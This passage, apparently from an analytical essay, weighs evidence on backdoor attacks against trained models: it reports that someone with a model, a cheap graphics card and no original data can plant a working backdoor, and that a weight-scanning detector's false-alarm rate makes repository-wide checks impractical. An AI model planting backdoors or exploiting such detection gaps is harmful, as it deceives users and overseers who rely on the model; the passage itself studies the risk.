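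The experiments support the claim that more people could carry out an attack, because they show that someone with a trained model, a cheap graphics card and none of the original data can plant a backdoor that works on test inputs. They provide very little evidence about how many people will want to do this, or how often they will succeed outside a laboratory.

To get better evidence on how often attacks happen, researchers would have to check the weights of published models, but false alarms are again the obstacle. Zeng and colleagues report a detector that catches 91.4% of models altered with their own method but also flags 9.7% of clean ones. At that rate, it would raise more than 300,000 false alarms across the repositories in Düzgün's scan.
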